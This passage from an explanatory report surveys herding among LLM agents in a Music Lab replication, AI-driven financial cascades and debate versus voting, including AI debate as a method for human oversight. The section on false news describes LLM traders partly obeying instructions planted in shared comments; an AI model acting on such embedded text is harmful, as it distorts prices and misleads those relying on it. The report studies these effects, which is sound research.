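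In the first of two such experiments, the site showed the songs in a random grid. In the second, the eight worlds with counts listed the most downloaded songs first, which made popularity more influential.

Songs became more unequal in popularity when people could see the download counts, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, the differences between them suggest that visitors copied one another, but do not show how much of the copying was an information cascade in the strict sense. A visitor might have taken downloads as a sign of quality, wanted to hear what others were hearing, or started at the top of the list.

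The unpredictability of cultural markets also depends on how a site uses social information. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, reports experimental evidence that social influence does not inherently make these markets unpredictable.

### When popular mistakes correct themselves

A worse option can lose its lead even when popularity biases every choice. Van de Rijt explains this by comparing the share of earlier people who chose the worse option with the probability that the next person will choose it. The worse option can keep its lead only if that probability is at least as large as that share.

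Suppose only 15% of people would choose the worse option on their own, but by chance 95% of the early choosers did. If later people give equal weight to their own preference and the option's popularity, 55% of them choose it. Once this second group is as large as the first, the total share has fallen to 75%. Only 45% of the next people then choose it, and the share keeps falling towards 15%, so the early mistake disappears even though popularity influences everyone.

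When people give more weight to popularity, a worse option's share falls more slowly. But it keeps falling as long as they give some fixed weight to their own preference and the rest to popularity. A worse option stays ahead only if people respond more than proportionally to popularity, so that a 60% majority, for example, attracts at least 60% of the next choosers. In the experiments on majority force, where neither option is better, some LLM agents respond this strongly.

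Van de Rijt found signs of self-correction in all six experimental studies he reanalysed. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given an obviously wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one of the others gave the right answer. If even a unanimous majority can get people to repeat a wrong answer only 37% of the time, that answer will not persist in a long sequence. In van de Rijt's own experiment, which had longer sequences, the better option became dominant in every trial.

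Music Lab shows a similar drift. In a 2022 chapter with the same title as his article, van de Rijt found that as choices accumulated, downloads became more closely aligned with the songs' appeal, measured by their popularity in the independent world. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) applied his method to the original data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Between the first and second halves of the downloads, the average rank correlation between downloads and appeal rose from 0.633 to 0.773 in the first experiment and from 0.575 to 0.660 in the second. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds.

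These results apply where unpopular options are as easy to find as popular ones, nobody benefits from matching others, and nobody punishes dissent. Many real markets do not meet these conditions. For example, a shop that stocks only bestsellers gives customers no chance to correct its ranking, and a messaging app becomes more useful as more people join it.

### Language models in Music Lab

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with 168,480 LLM agents running on 13 models. They used a program to generate 48 new songs so that the models could not have seen them in training. The agents saw only the songs' titles and lyrics.

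Each agent had an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It first saw all 48 titles and had to select four. It then read the lyrics of those songs and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

For each model, the researchers compared three conditions:

- In the independent condition, 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order without any counts.
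- Under weak influence, eight separate worlds of 720 agents each saw the counts, but with the titles in random order.
- Under strong influence, another eight worlds of 720 agents saw the counts with the most recommended songs at the top.

The main measure was how far the songs' shares of all recommendations moved away from their shares in the independent world. If p is a song's share in a world with counts and q its share in the independent world, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

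Σ p × ln(p/q)

summed over all songs. It is 0 if nothing has changed and grows as songs gain shares that they would not have gained otherwise.

On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people had in Music Lab under weak influence, and about four times as far under strong influence. Based on the ratios that Hashemi and colleagues report, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, diverged roughly five times as far as people under weak influence and 1.7 times as far under strong influence. The other eight models diverged roughly 12 and 5 times as far, respectively. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people.

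The ratios of nine and four are only a rough guide to how much more the models copied, because they partly reflect how each population behaved without any influence. LLM agents had much more uniform tastes than people, so their independent recommendations were already concentrated on fewer songs. The divergence formula gives extra weight to songs that succeed when they would otherwise have had almost no recommendations. A song that rises to a 10% share adds 0.46 to the divergence if its independent share was 0.1%, but only 0.16 if it was 2%.

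The differences between worlds are clearer evidence of copying. Among the eight non-reasoning models under strong influence, a song's share differed between two worlds by an average of 2.9 percentage points, which is more than the average song's entire share of 2.1%. Between random halves of the independent world, the difference was only 0.3 points. A monoculture could explain why agents running on one model like the same songs, but not why eight groups of those agents settled on different songs.

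All 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence. Under strong influence, when the list was in order of popularity, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more predictable than people. The claim that LLM agents herd more than people therefore holds for most of the models, but not for the best three under strong influence.

### Early choices and later corrections

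Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether a song's later success depended more on its appeal or on the first 30 agents in its world, who made up about 4% of the total. The table shows the correlation between songs' shares in the worlds with counts and their shares in the independent world (appeal), and between their later shares and their shares among the first 30 agents (early choices).

| Population | Appeal, weak | Early choices, weak | Appeal, strong | Early choices, strong |
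|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In Gemma's worlds under strong influence, the first 30 agents in effect decided the result for the other 690. Early choices predicted the result better than the songs' appeal did for every model under strong influence, and for every model except GPT-5 under weak influence. For people, appeal mattered more when the songs were not ordered by popularity.

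A high correlation with early choices does not by itself prove copying, because the first 30 agents and the later ones run on the same model and would agree to some extent even if they never saw the counts. The gap between the two correlations is more informative. Under strong influence, it averaged 0.19 for reasoning models and 0.60 for the others.

The models also did not reliably correct themselves. The correlation between popularity and appeal rose in some worlds and fell in others, with an average change near zero under strong influence. It stayed positive for every model. More capable models copied less but did not consistently correct themselves either. The worlds ended after 720 agents, so a slower correction remains possible.

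### Whether more capable models herd less

Models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability, diverged less from their independent choices. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. Higher-scoring models also showed less unpredictability relative to their independent condition, with correlations of −0.73 and −0.72.

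With 13 models, the effect of ability is hard to separate from that of reasoning, because the reasoning models had an average index score of 32, compared with 11 for the others. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models with a score of 19, but the correlation with appeal under strong influence was 0.39 for GPT-5 nano and 0.63 for DeepSeek-R1. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, it was 0.67. Knowing a model's index score and whether it reasons is therefore not a good substitute for testing it in a group.

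The trend suggests that newer models may be less prone to herding on simple tasks like this one. Hashemi and colleagues caution that harder tasks, conversation between agents and rewards for agreement could increase herding.

### How far the human comparison goes

The people in Music Lab listened to recordings and decided what to download for themselves, while the LLM agents read lyrics and decided what to recommend to others. An agent could reasonably treat a high count as evidence of what others would like, so copying made more sense for the agents than for people choosing their own music. People could sample as many songs as they liked, but agents had to select four. In the first Music Lab experiment, people saw a grid rather than a list. Only a new experiment in which people and LLM agents do the same task could show how much of the difference in results comes from the agents themselves.

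Even when the songs were in random order, people strongly preferred those near the top of the list, while most models chose about equally often from every position. Some of what looked like human copying in the ranked worlds was therefore probably a habit of starting at the top. Hashemi and colleagues argue that, if anything, this makes their estimate of the gap between people and models under strong influence too small. However, seeing counts might have made the agents pay more attention to the top, which the independent condition would not have revealed. Neither possibility affects the results under weak influence, where the order was random for every agent.

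All the agents in each population also ran on the same model. They differed in age and musical taste but shared the same underlying tendency to respond to counts. A mixed crowd might include members that ignore popularity and keep recommending neglected songs. Hashemi and colleagues did not test mixtures of models or groups of people and LLM agents, so it is unknown whether such members would be enough to correct a ranking.

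The main pattern held in two other checks. Making the non-reasoning models' answers less random slightly increased their average divergence under strong influence, from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents select 12 songs instead of four reduced the average across all models from 1.19 to 0.75, so the four-song limit explains only part of the effect.

### Agents that are slow to enter a cascade

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents decide in turn whether to buy a car of unknown quality. Each agent saw the earlier agents' decisions and received a private message about the car, along with the probability that the message was right. The agents gave too little weight to messages that agreed with their existing beliefs and too much to those that disagreed.

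An agent that reasons correctly ignores its own signal once the public belief, the probability implied by earlier choices, exceeds the signal's accuracy. In the seed example, signals are right 67% of the time and the public belief after two adoptions is 5/7, or 71%, so a cascade begins. Arghal and colleagues found that LLM agents needed a stronger public belief before they ignored their own signals. This can help the group. If agents followed their signals until the public belief passed 80%, and later agents interpreted those choices correctly, the eventual cascade would be right more than 80% of the time.

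*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) proves that LLM agents will form a cascade after a finite number of steps if they follow a set procedure for combining their own observations with earlier actions. This extends the classic result to systems built in this way, but the proof does not cover agents without the procedure.

The amount of private evidence may explain why agents resisted the crowd when buying cars but followed it when choosing songs. Every car buyer had a message of known accuracy, while an agent choosing a song had only a title, such as "Plastic Moons", to weigh against a count of earlier recommendations. Even an agent that overweights its own evidence has little reason to ignore the count if it knows almost nothing about the song. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which models conformed more when they were less certain of their answers.

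In the song experiment, popularity also determined what agents read. Even if agents had ignored the counts when judging the lyrics, popular songs would still have gained more recommendations because more agents selected them. This fits the lower divergence when agents could select 12 songs. In the car experiment, by contrast, every agent received evidence about the same car.

The two studies also measured different things. Arghal and colleagues compared how an agent's belief changed with how an ideal reasoner's would, while Hashemi and colleagues measured the combined effect of hundreds of choices. A slight preference for popular songs might be hard to detect in one agent but have a large effect on a group, because each choice changes the counts that later agents see.

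No study has directly tested any of these explanations. An experiment could give each song agent a short review of every song before it sees the counts, and vary how reliably the reviews predict the agent's own later judgment of the lyrics. If lack of evidence causes the herding, more reliable reviews should reduce it. If agents still followed the counts when the reviews were reliable, the more likely cause would be a general tendency to choose whatever is popular.

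## Synchronised selling in financial markets

In a financial cascade, each sale lowers the price, and the lower price forces or triggers the next sale. Unlike an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices because they infer that others know something, this process doesn't require anyone to infer anything. Economists call such forced selling a fire sale. For example, a fund that borrowed money to buy shares may have to sell some when their value falls, because its lender demands more cash. Another fund may run a program that sells once losses reach a set limit.

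A fund that has reached its loss limit has to sell even if its manager knows that the earlier sales reflected no new information about the shares' value and that the shares are now cheap. A fire sale stops when buyers with money to spend step in. The falling price helps attract them, but they may arrive late.

### Ten funds and their triggers

Suppose ten funds hold the same share, each fund's sale lowers the price by one point, and bad news has just lowered it by five. If all ten funds sell after a fall of five points, the price falls by 15 in total, and only a third of that is due to the news. If the funds instead sell at different thresholds, from 5 to 50 points in steps of five, one fund sells and the total fall is 6. The next fund sells only after a fall of 10, so the selling stops.

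Varied triggers help only if the gaps between them are larger than the price drop each sale causes. With triggers at 5, 6, 7 and up to 14 points, each sale sets off the next and the fall again reaches 15 points. Triggers five points apart also fail if buyers are so scarce that each sale lowers the price by five points. All ten funds then sell, and the price falls by 55 points, as it would with a shared trigger.

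Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, describes the feedback with a number called the loop gain, κ (kappa), which is the further fall that selling causes for each point the price has already fallen. An initial fall of Δ then grows to

Δ + κΔ + κ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − κ)

With κ = 0.5, an initial fall of five points grows to ten, and with κ = 0.8 it grows to 25. If κ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and prices stop falling only when the sellers run out of shares or new buyers arrive. κ is larger when more of the market follows the selling rule and when each sale moves the price more.

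Rules of this kind long predate AI agents. When share prices crashed in October 1987, investors were managing $60–90 billion of shares with "portfolio insurance" formulas, which required them to sell as prices fell.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints its executive summary. Much of the story concerns the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

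| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | After bad news about European debt, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, sold about 2,000 of the roughly 3,300 contracts they had built up. The E-Mini fell about 3%. |
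| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy shrank to $58 million, and the E-Mini fell another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed. The price stabilised and soon began to rise. |
| 2:51 | The sell program finished while prices were rising rapidly. |
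| 3:00 | Most shares were back at normal prices. |

The sell program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however fast that meant selling. If others traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, its target for the next minute was 900, and if they traded 50,000, it was 4,500. When high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. It finished selling in about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

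The selling spread to shares because some traders bought the cheap E-Minis and sold the underlying shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to trade shares had systems that paused after large price moves, and their staff then had to decide whether to continue. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, and a significant number withdrew completely, leaving almost no buyers for some shares. The sell orders for these shares included stop-loss orders, which investors place in advance to sell if a price falls to a certain level, so falling prices triggered sales, as with the ten funds.

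A few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only remaining quotes were placeholders that nobody expected to use. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 prices.

### The dispute over the cause

The official report gives the sell program a central role. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, replied that its markets had functioned properly all day and stressed the bad news from Europe. The exchange had an interest in this view. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

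The report's own numbers fit Chilton's reading best. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors with lasting reasons to sell, including the one running the program, had sold more than 80,000, while those with lasting reasons to buy had bought about 50,000. The program's sales were larger than the gap of 30,000 between the two groups, but the other sellers had sold even more. The program then sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in about six minutes while the price was rising. An order of that size therefore did not have to crash the market, but it did so at a time when buyers were disappearing.

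The role of high-frequency traders is also in dispute. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, revised 2014) concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading immediately at the available prices, ahead of slower participants. A later version found that their pattern of trading did not change when prices fell, so they did not panic, but they also did not step in as buyers when buyers were needed. In a summary for the LSE, the researchers say that such traders sell before prices fall, unlike traditional market makers.

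In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home near London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders. How much his orders contributed to the flash crash of May 2010 remains uncertain.

The trading programs in the 2010 Flash Crash followed fixed rules, so the crash is evidence about automated trading, not about language models. The evidence on LLM investors so far comes from experiments and simulations.

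### Runs on a simulated fund

A fund can also suffer a run, in which investors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. Suppose ten investors each have $100 in a fund. Each can withdraw $100 today or stay and get $110 later, minus $3 for every other investor who withdraws, because the fund has to sell assets cheaply to pay them. An investor should therefore stay if they expect at most three others to withdraw, and leave if they expect four or more to. This gives two equilibria, one in which everyone stays and one in which everyone leaves. If staying pays $130 before these losses, it is better to stay even if all nine others leave, and if it pays $95, it is better to leave even if all nine stay.

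*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, puts AI investors into a more detailed version of this game. The European Central Bank published the paper, but the views are the researchers' own. They compared LLM investors with Q-learning programs, the trial-and-error learners used in the pricing experiments.

When the fund could not default, both kinds of investor left if its prospects were weak and stayed if they were strong. When default was possible, the Q-learning investors withdrew even from funds with strong prospects. They had learned from defaults during training to avoid staying invested, much as the Q-learning traders learned from bad luck to avoid large purchases.

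LLM investors avoided this mistake because they reasoned from expected payoffs. When prospects were middling, however, both outcomes were equilibria, and identical agents with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Some left and some stayed, and their withdrawals were hard to predict.

Giving each LLM investor a slightly different private signal about the fund made their decisions more alike. An investor with a very bad signal leaves the fund regardless of what the others do. An investor with a slightly better signal can expect some others to have very bad ones and leave, so it makes sense to leave too. Good signals lead investors to stay by the same reasoning, and the result is a cutoff below which everyone leaves. This agreement makes the outcome easier to predict, but it does not protect a fund whose prospects fall just below the cutoff.

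*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (ECB, 2026), the researchers' summary, describes reasoning models as less prone to runs than learning programs. The study compared these two kinds of software with each other and with a theoretical benchmark. No people played the game, so the results do not show whether LLM investors are less prone to runs than human investors.

### Bubbles in laboratory markets

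In a bubble, prices rise because people expect them to rise further, which leaves them a long way to fall. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a laboratory experiment in which groups of people had produced bubbles. Six LLM agents forecast a share price over 50 periods. The share pays an average dividend of 3 per period, and cash earns 5% interest, so the share is worth 3/0.05 = 60. The market price in each period is

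price = (average forecast for the next period + 3)/1.05

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60, but only about 98 if everyone forecasts 100. High prices therefore drift slowly back towards 60 unless the agents expect them to keep rising. For example, a price of 100 lasts only if the average forecast is at least 102.

Some leading models among the 15 settled on a price of 60, the share's value, while others produced bubbles much like those people produce. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the share's value, for at least three periods.

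Mixing models did not reliably calm the market. The same mixture could settle at the share's correct value of 60 in one run and produce repeated bubbles in another. This sometimes happened even though only a minority of its agents produced bubbles when placed with copies of themselves. Advanced models that valued the share correctly among copies of themselves began to follow trends when others did. The payment rule encouraged this because a forecast off by more than 7 earned nothing. An agent that kept forecasting 60 while the others pushed the price to 200 would have earned nothing, despite being right about the share's value. Gemini 3 Flash raised its profits by anticipating the others, which made prices more volatile.

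The agents only made forecasts, and a formula set the price. They managed no money and had no lender or loss limit, so the experiment shows how their combined expectations can create a bubble, but not how forced selling would end one.

### False news that everyone reads

Shared information can make AI traders distort prices they would otherwise steady. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which LLM traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90, and the LLM traders had an accurate signal of it. The more LLM traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value.

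The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high. With only LLM traders in the market, the average gap between price and value rose to between five and seven times the gap with random traders. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments the share fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

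The test was harsh because the comments were unanimous, never stopped and told the agents to trade on the lower value. Some of the damage therefore came from agents following instructions in text they should have treated with suspicion. Each condition was also run only three times. The mechanism is still plausible, because traders with the same false information err in the same direction, so their errors cannot cancel out.

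The paper's title refers to a different test, in which seven models responded to 64 market scenarios. Ross and colleagues removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and value, and found that more capable models agreed more in what remained. The shared part was about half of a single model's variance. At that level of agreement, averaging any number of such traders would reduce the variance no more than averaging about two independent ones. However, what remained included reactions to price trends and analysts' views, which can be sensible, and the 21 pairs compared came from only seven models. The finding that more capable models agree more is therefore better supported than the suggestion that they make markets riskier.

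### A simulation of AI-managed savings

Kohli, an independent researcher working alone, simulated what would happen if AI advisers managed a large share of people's savings. The agents are programs with fixed rules rather than language models, but Kohli based many of the numbers on real data, including 33 years of returns on 20 large US shares and measurements of how much language models agree with one another. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them after a loss of 15%.

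The main measure is how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. This fall was 0.62% when the agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Risk grew with adoption, but less than proportionally, mainly because each further sale in the model moves the price less than the one before. Agents that checked their clients' risk daily and traded at once caused roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as much of this selling as an older kind of automated adviser that reviewed each client monthly.

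The concentration of AI providers made no clear difference to market-wide falls. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and at that concentration the agents' views were only about as varied as those of two independent investors. But these views mostly led agents to move money between shares, so they crowded into the same shares rather than all leaving the market. The market-wide selling came from the automated risk rules.

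This result depends on the simulation's separation of views from rules. Each agent has a fixed target for how much of a client's money to hold in shares, and its risk rule does not depend on which AI provider it uses. If a real language model also decided when to leave the market, a dominant provider would supply the rule as well as the views, and concentration could matter much more.

Concentration did matter when Kohli gave agents false information for five days. An error at a dominant provider serving 80% of agents lowered the market by up to 1.05%, compared with 0.19% for an error at one of ten equal providers. When the same false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2–1.3% whether or not one provider dominated. Diversity among providers therefore protects against one faulty model but not against false information that reaches them all.

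Kohli also replayed past crises with AI agents added. With 10% of the market, the agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, making the final low about 1.5 points shallower. These counterfactual estimates leave out traders who would see the agents' sales coming and either buy the cheap shares or sell ahead of them.

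### Whether AI agents panic less than people

Some evidence suggests that AI investors would make markets calmer. LLM investors did not withdraw from funds with strong prospects, and LLM traders with accurate information moved prices towards the true value. Saxena and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which older models produced fewer bubbles than people, and another in which newer reasoning models traded an asset based on its value. People also add to crises, as in 2010, when frightened staff at trading firms withdrew from the market.

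A fire sale does not require panic, though. None of the ten funds in the example panics, and a program that sells after a 15% loss is equally dangerous whether its user is calm or nervous. An AI adviser that promptly carries out its client's loss limit may do more damage than a person who hesitates. There is also little evidence comparing AI with human traders, since the fund experiment used theory as its benchmark and the experiment with false comments used random traders. The laboratory bubble experiments did compare models with people, but the results were mixed. Some models matched people's worst behaviour, and models that had traded calmly did so less in mixed groups.

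Replacing nervous investors with LLM agents could reduce runs that start from fear alone, but it could also make sharp falls worse if the agents follow similar risk rules or read the same false news.

### Circuit breakers, varied triggers and limits on automation

A circuit breaker stops trading after a large price move. The best-known example of one that seemed to work is the five-second pause in E-Mini trading in 2010, after which the price immediately stopped falling. According to the official report, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. This is consistent with the pause having caused the recovery, but a single case cannot prove it. US exchanges then introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* describes as pauses after a move of 10% within five minutes.

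A pause helps only if buyers use it to return. If the exchange stops trading when the ten funds have pushed the fall to 8 points, seven funds still have to sell, and without new buyers the fall will reach 15 anyway. The effect also depends on who pauses. The futures exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, but when trading firms paused their own systems, the buyers left and the sellers remained. If AI agents all have the same false information, they may return from the pause with the same orders.

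Varied triggers and slower selling take effect earlier. The table shows how they changed the agents' worst five-day effect in Kohli's simulation when the agents had a 5% market share.

| Measure | Change in the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | no clear change |
| Selling spread over five days | −24% |
| Varied risk rules | −52% |
| A cap on AI trading on days of heavy AI orders | −35% |
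| The last three together | −63% |

None of these measures had a clear cost for clients. The best one depends on the selling rule. Varying the rules reduced the falls by 65% when all agents responded to volatility, but by a statistically insignificant 8% when they all responded to losses. Spreading sales over several days was more useful against the loss rule. Adding random noise to the agents' views made matters worse, because the agents traded far more.

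Varying the triggers for selling requires clients to choose differently from one another, like people trying to avoid a crowded bar. No client wants to be the last to sell, so a platform would probably have to assign the different triggers itself, either at random or according to each client's tolerance for losses.

A trading cap set as a share of volume loosens when volume rises. The simulation cannot show this weakness because Kohli's cap is a share of normal daily volume, which the model holds fixed. The sell program of 2010 was limited to 9% of recent volume, but volume rose sharply as fast traders passed contracts among themselves, and the limit rose with it. A cap in contracts or dollars, or one that tightens when offers to buy disappear, would avoid this problem.

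### What regulators say

Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that autonomous AI agents could cause a market meltdown if they all responded to the same signal in the same way at the same moment, and that new rules may be necessary (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). Her warning is not evidence that such a meltdown has happened.

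DWealth News' *Is AI Going to Crash Financial Markets?* reports that in June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on sound practices for using AI in finance and separately named AI as a possible source of new vulnerabilities. The Board asked firms to understand the risks of depending on AI, including reliance on a small number of suppliers, but did not advise them against using it.

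If Kohli's simulation is right, watching AI providers would give regulators little warning of a market-wide fall. Across 240 simulated markets with varied settings, the concentration of providers did not predict later AI-driven selling at all. An index based on the agents' combined orders, market volatility and the effect of orders on prices explained about 56% of the variation in that selling. Regulators could calculate the combined orders without seeing any individual client's trades, but such data do not yet exist at scale, so nobody has tested the index on a real market.

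## How errors get corrected without a central checker

When a group has no central checker, a mistake lasts until one of its members corrects it and the others respond. Four conditions have to hold:

- Visibility: somebody can tell that the outcome may be wrong.
- Independent evidence: somebody has evidence that did not come from the crowd.
- Reward: that person gains by acting on the evidence.
- Spread: the others respond, so that the outcome changes.

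The hikers who took the wrong path, for example, will turn round only if the path starts to lead downhill, one of them has a map, that hiker cares more about reaching the hut than avoiding an argument, and the others listen.

### A wrong price, a wrong consensus and a wrong vote

A market rewards people for correcting errors. Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that prices pool knowledge because traders who know better can profit by correcting a mispriced contract. Their trades also move the price for everybody, so the correction spreads. The weak point is that errors are hard to see, because traders cannot tell an informed price from a random one. This is partly why the random price changes on Manifold lasted for weeks. The reward can also be too small to cover the cost of research, the problem Grossman and Stiglitz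 described.

A network that has reached a wrong consensus lacks the independent evidence needed to correct it. In the star network, everyone ends up near 110, although the outer members' first estimates averaged 100. By then everyone has abandoned their first estimate, and no disagreement remains to suggest a mistake. In an information cascade, by contrast, each newcomer still has a private signal but has no incentive to act on it, because following the crowd works better for them. In the song experiment, groups of LLM agents did not reliably recover from such early mistakes.

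When a majority vote is wrong, voting alone gives the minority no way to correct the others. Suppose five doctors vote three to two for the wrong diagnosis. The two in the minority may have noticed something the others missed, but the vote records only their answers. If all five made the same mistake, the group also lacks independent evidence that could reveal it. A debate lets the minority explain its reasons, but this helps only if the others can recognise a good argument.

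### Whether debate beats a plain vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a small language model answer questions from seven test sets. In a plain vote, the most common answer won. In a debate, the copies read one another's answers and could revise their own for several rounds before the vote. In a third version, a central agent combined the answers in each round. The table shows average accuracy, with two rounds of debate.

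| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate among all five | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Plain vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |

With Qwen, voting beat debate because of arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. On the other six test sets, both averaged about 73%. With Llama, voting was about 2.5 percentage points ahead even with arithmetic excluded. Voting also needed only five answers per question, while a two-round debate needed 15. Longer debates were slightly less accurate on average.

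Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which agents count one another's answers as evidence. Suppose each agent gives a weight of 6 to the right answer and 4 to a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, of which three are right on average, and adds them to its weights. The new weights are 9 and 6, which is still 60%. Four right answers would have raised the belief to 67% and two would have lowered it to 53%, but the expected belief stays the same however long the debate lasts, which makes the process a martingale.

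The agents in the proof's model count answers without examining the arguments, so the proof leaves out the main reason to hold a debate. An agent that can spot a mistake in its own reasoning should move towards the truth on average. Kota cites the psychologist Patrick Laughlin, who distinguished tasks where one member can demonstrate the right answer to the rest from matters of judgment, where the majority usually wins. Arithmetic belongs to the first group, yet debate lowered Qwen's accuracy on it from 81% for a single agent to 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. A small model may therefore fail to use a good argument even when it could check that argument.

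An earlier and better-known result favoured debate. Kota reports that Du and colleagues raised arithmetic accuracy from about 70% to 95% by having three agents debate for two rounds. But the 70% is for a single model working alone, and Choi and colleagues' results suggest that voting without debate could have produced much of the gain. Kota also cites *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), which found that accuracy often falls as a debate goes on and that adding a weaker model to a group of stronger ones can make the group perform worse.

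Choi and colleagues also tried a 32-billion-parameter model, and voting and debate again performed about equally well. All of their models are much weaker than the strongest ones in use today, so better models might still gain more from debate.

### Debates in front of a judge

In another kind of debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. AI safety researchers hope this will let people supervise systems that know more than they do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested this kind of debate with 507 human judgments and over 75,000 by language models.

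Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose the statement they thought was true before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In a comparison condition called consultancy, one AI argued for one of the two statements, which could be the false one, and the judge could ask it questions.

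Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%. In another condition, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

The evidence that people changed their minds is stronger than the evidence that they ended up well informed. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be a return to a more typical level. The percentages imply that this group had about 90 people, too few to clearly distinguish its final accuracy of 57.6% from guessing. People who read a debate before discussing it in groups also improved, from 52.0% to 63.0%, but this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

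The next table shows the results for people and for AI judges that had no instructions to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no |
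| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

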